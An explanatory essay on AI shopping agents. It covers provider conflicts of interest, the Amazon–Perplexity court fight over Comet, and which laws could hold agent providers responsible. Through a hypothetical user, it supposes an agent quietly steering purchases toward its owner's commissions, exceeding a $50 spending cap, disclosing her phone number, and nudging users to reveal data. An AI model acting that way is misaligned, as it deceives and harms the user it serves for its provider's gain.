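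In 2025, Meta changed its policies so that it could use people's conversations with its AI chatbot to target advertising. Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records the change in Instagram's terms. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the next worry was whether the chatbot would nudge people into disclosing things that made them easier to target. Meta's promise about Muse is stricter, but it covers only data that comes from Muse. If Muse buys Ana's shoes from a shop that reports its sales to Meta, Meta's advertising business may still learn about the purchase.

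Amazon has a different conflict because it owns a store. It has a shopping chatbot called Rufus and has tested "Buy For Me", which buys goods from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon also sells sponsored placements. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* points out that an agent that goes straight to the best product is bad for that business. Commissions are a third source of conflict. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase but promised that the fee wouldn't influence product results.

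None of this proves that any of these agents favours its owner. Providers also have reasons to protect users, most obviously subscriptions. Suppose Ana pays a provider $240 a year, and steering her purchases would bring in another $60. If she would cancel at once on finding out, steering pays only if the chance of her finding out is below 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but a provider could meet that condition fairly easily, because Ana wouldn't notice anything wrong unless she knew about the $44 shoes. A provider has no subscription to lose when the user is on a free plan, and Muse is free for most purposes, though it also has paid plans.

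Reputation has the same weakness. It does more to enforce spending caps than to discourage quiet favouritism. Meta's history of privacy controversies gives it a strong reason to avoid another one, and if its agent spent $70 against a $50 cap, Ana could post the receipt online. If the agent chose the $49 pair, she would be satisfied and have no reason to complain.

The payment service Link also covers Muse's purchases for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns. A refund for a price drop might recover some of an overpayment. But the listed protections don't include cases where the agent buys something Ana had told it not to buy.

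### Amazon against Perplexity

Ana could avoid these conflicts by choosing an agent from a company that doesn't sell shoes or advertising, if shops gave it access. Rory Van Loo, a law professor whose work Pasquale and Carter build on, has studied "consumer agents", intermediaries that deal with a business on a consumer's behalf. His examples include an app that gathered people's social media accounts in one place and a tool that let Facebook users unfollow everyone at once. Large companies have often sent the developers of such tools cease-and-desist letters, and a small developer usually gives in because fighting means risking "your finances, mental health and years of your life". Van Loo thinks consumer agents need more legal support, and Pasquale and Carter suggest requiring companies to let customers delegate access to their accounts.

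Perplexity, an AI search company, was big enough to fight Amazon in court. The assistant in its Comet browser can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, but was now sending them in without notice, and in November Amazon sued.

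The case first depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, concluded that an agent may be breaking the law if the website forbids it, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction within days and threw it out on 4 August.

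McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges decided the user was the person who "accesses" a computer under the hacking law. The assistant was only "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. But they limited the ruling to the hacking laws and the facts before them, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

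The ruling may not help every agent. Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers, but Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, so a court could decide that Meta, rather than the user, is gaining access.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law. According to a headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

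Both sides claim to be defending the customer. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity says Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" and would rather show people ads and sponsored results. Amazon replies that Comet makes shopping worse and doesn't let people find the best prices. In Amazon's view, agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

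The delivery comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public under its own brand, while Comet logs in to Ana's existing account and buys what she asked for, which is closer to sending a friend to the shop. Amazon has a better case when it complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, since a shop has good reasons to want to know whether it is dealing with software. But Amazon is likely to block an agent that does identify itself. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves and shops to admit them, within reasonable security limits, would address both problems.

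Amazon also accuses Muse of capturing customers' credentials, but Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Both could be right, because the machine that runs Muse stores passwords that the model never sees.

The message that Muse's users now see on Amazon refers to its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Ana agreed to them only in the sense that she once clicked a button. Amazon's new strategy depends on this kind of small print, which Kar and Yu want courts to stop enforcing. Ana chose Comet more deliberately, but that doesn't make Perplexity her representative on every question either. If Amazon succeeds, she will be able to use only Amazon's own agents when she shops there. Pasquale and Carter expected companies to promote lenient agents over strict ones, but a large shop can get much the same result by blocking every agent except its own.

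### Which law would make the provider answer?

Suppose Ana's agent ignores her instructions, buys $70 boots and gives the shop her phone number. American law has clear rules on contracts made by software, and under them Ana may well owe the shop $70. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act does too, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

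She could argue that an order above her cap wasn't attributable to her. That argument is easier to make if the shop had received a signed mandate stating the cap than if it had no way of knowing about it. The model law also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, but not mistakes made by their own software. Neither statute decides whether the provider must reimburse her. Pasquale and Carter note that she might seek compensation from the developer, though the law on this is still developing slowly.

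Rules against deceptive claims could apply directly to the provider. Meta has publicly said that Muse checks with people before it buys anything, so if it regularly didn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. But these rules cover only a company's own claims. Ana set the $50 cap herself, and a provider that had promised only a helpful shopping assistant might not have deceived her by exceeding it. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by making detailed promises than by staying vague, which is a poor incentive. Individuals also can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, although many states have consumer laws that let them sue.

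California's privacy law lets people appoint an authorised agent to send companies their privacy requests, such as an opt-out or a demand to delete data. The regulations define this agent as a person or a business, so Ana's software can't be one, but the software's provider could. An authorised agent may use her information only to carry out her requests, verify them or prevent fraud. This restriction is close to a duty of loyalty, but it applies only to privacy requests, so a provider could follow it when filing her opt-outs and still take a commission on the shoes she buys.

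A general duty of loyalty would cover the commission. Pasquale and Carter suggest treating agents as fiduciaries, which would require them to advance their users' interests, as a lawyer must for a client. The Data Care Act, a bill in Congress, would have barred online services from using people's data to benefit themselves at a user's expense if doing so caused material harm or would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Versions introduced in 2018, 2021 and 2023 all failed. The bill might not have helped Ana anyway, because it governed the use of data, and an agent can recommend the more expensive shoes without using hers. A $5 loss also may not count as material harm.

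A loyalty duty would also be hard to apply when a user's interests conflict. If the $44 pair comes from a shop that sells its customer list, a loyal agent has to know whether Ana would pay $5 for privacy. Courts could more easily apply a narrower rule banning undisclosed commissions. The European Law Institute's 2025 model rules would require providers to disclose conflicts of interest before a consumer agrees to use an agent. Pasquale and Carter point out that people may not read this disclosure any more than they read other terms.

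They also raise the possibility of licensing, under which a provider would have to prove that its agent wasn't biased before releasing it. This would catch problems that users can't see for themselves. It could also favour large companies with legal departments over nonprofits such as Consumer Reports, which Pasquale and Carter would most like to see building agents. They suggest that governments could subsidize agents or build their own, as the US Digital Service did with free tax-filing software.

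Spain's data protection authority and the Ninth Circuit both called agents tools in 2026, but the Spanish guidance holds the deploying organization responsible, while the court concluded that the user was the one acting. So calling an agent a tool doesn't settle who is responsible for it. On Ana's errand, she chose the shoes and the cap, while the provider chose the model, the default settings and any commissions. To divide responsibility this way, a court would need a record of what she told the agent, and the provider may have the only one.
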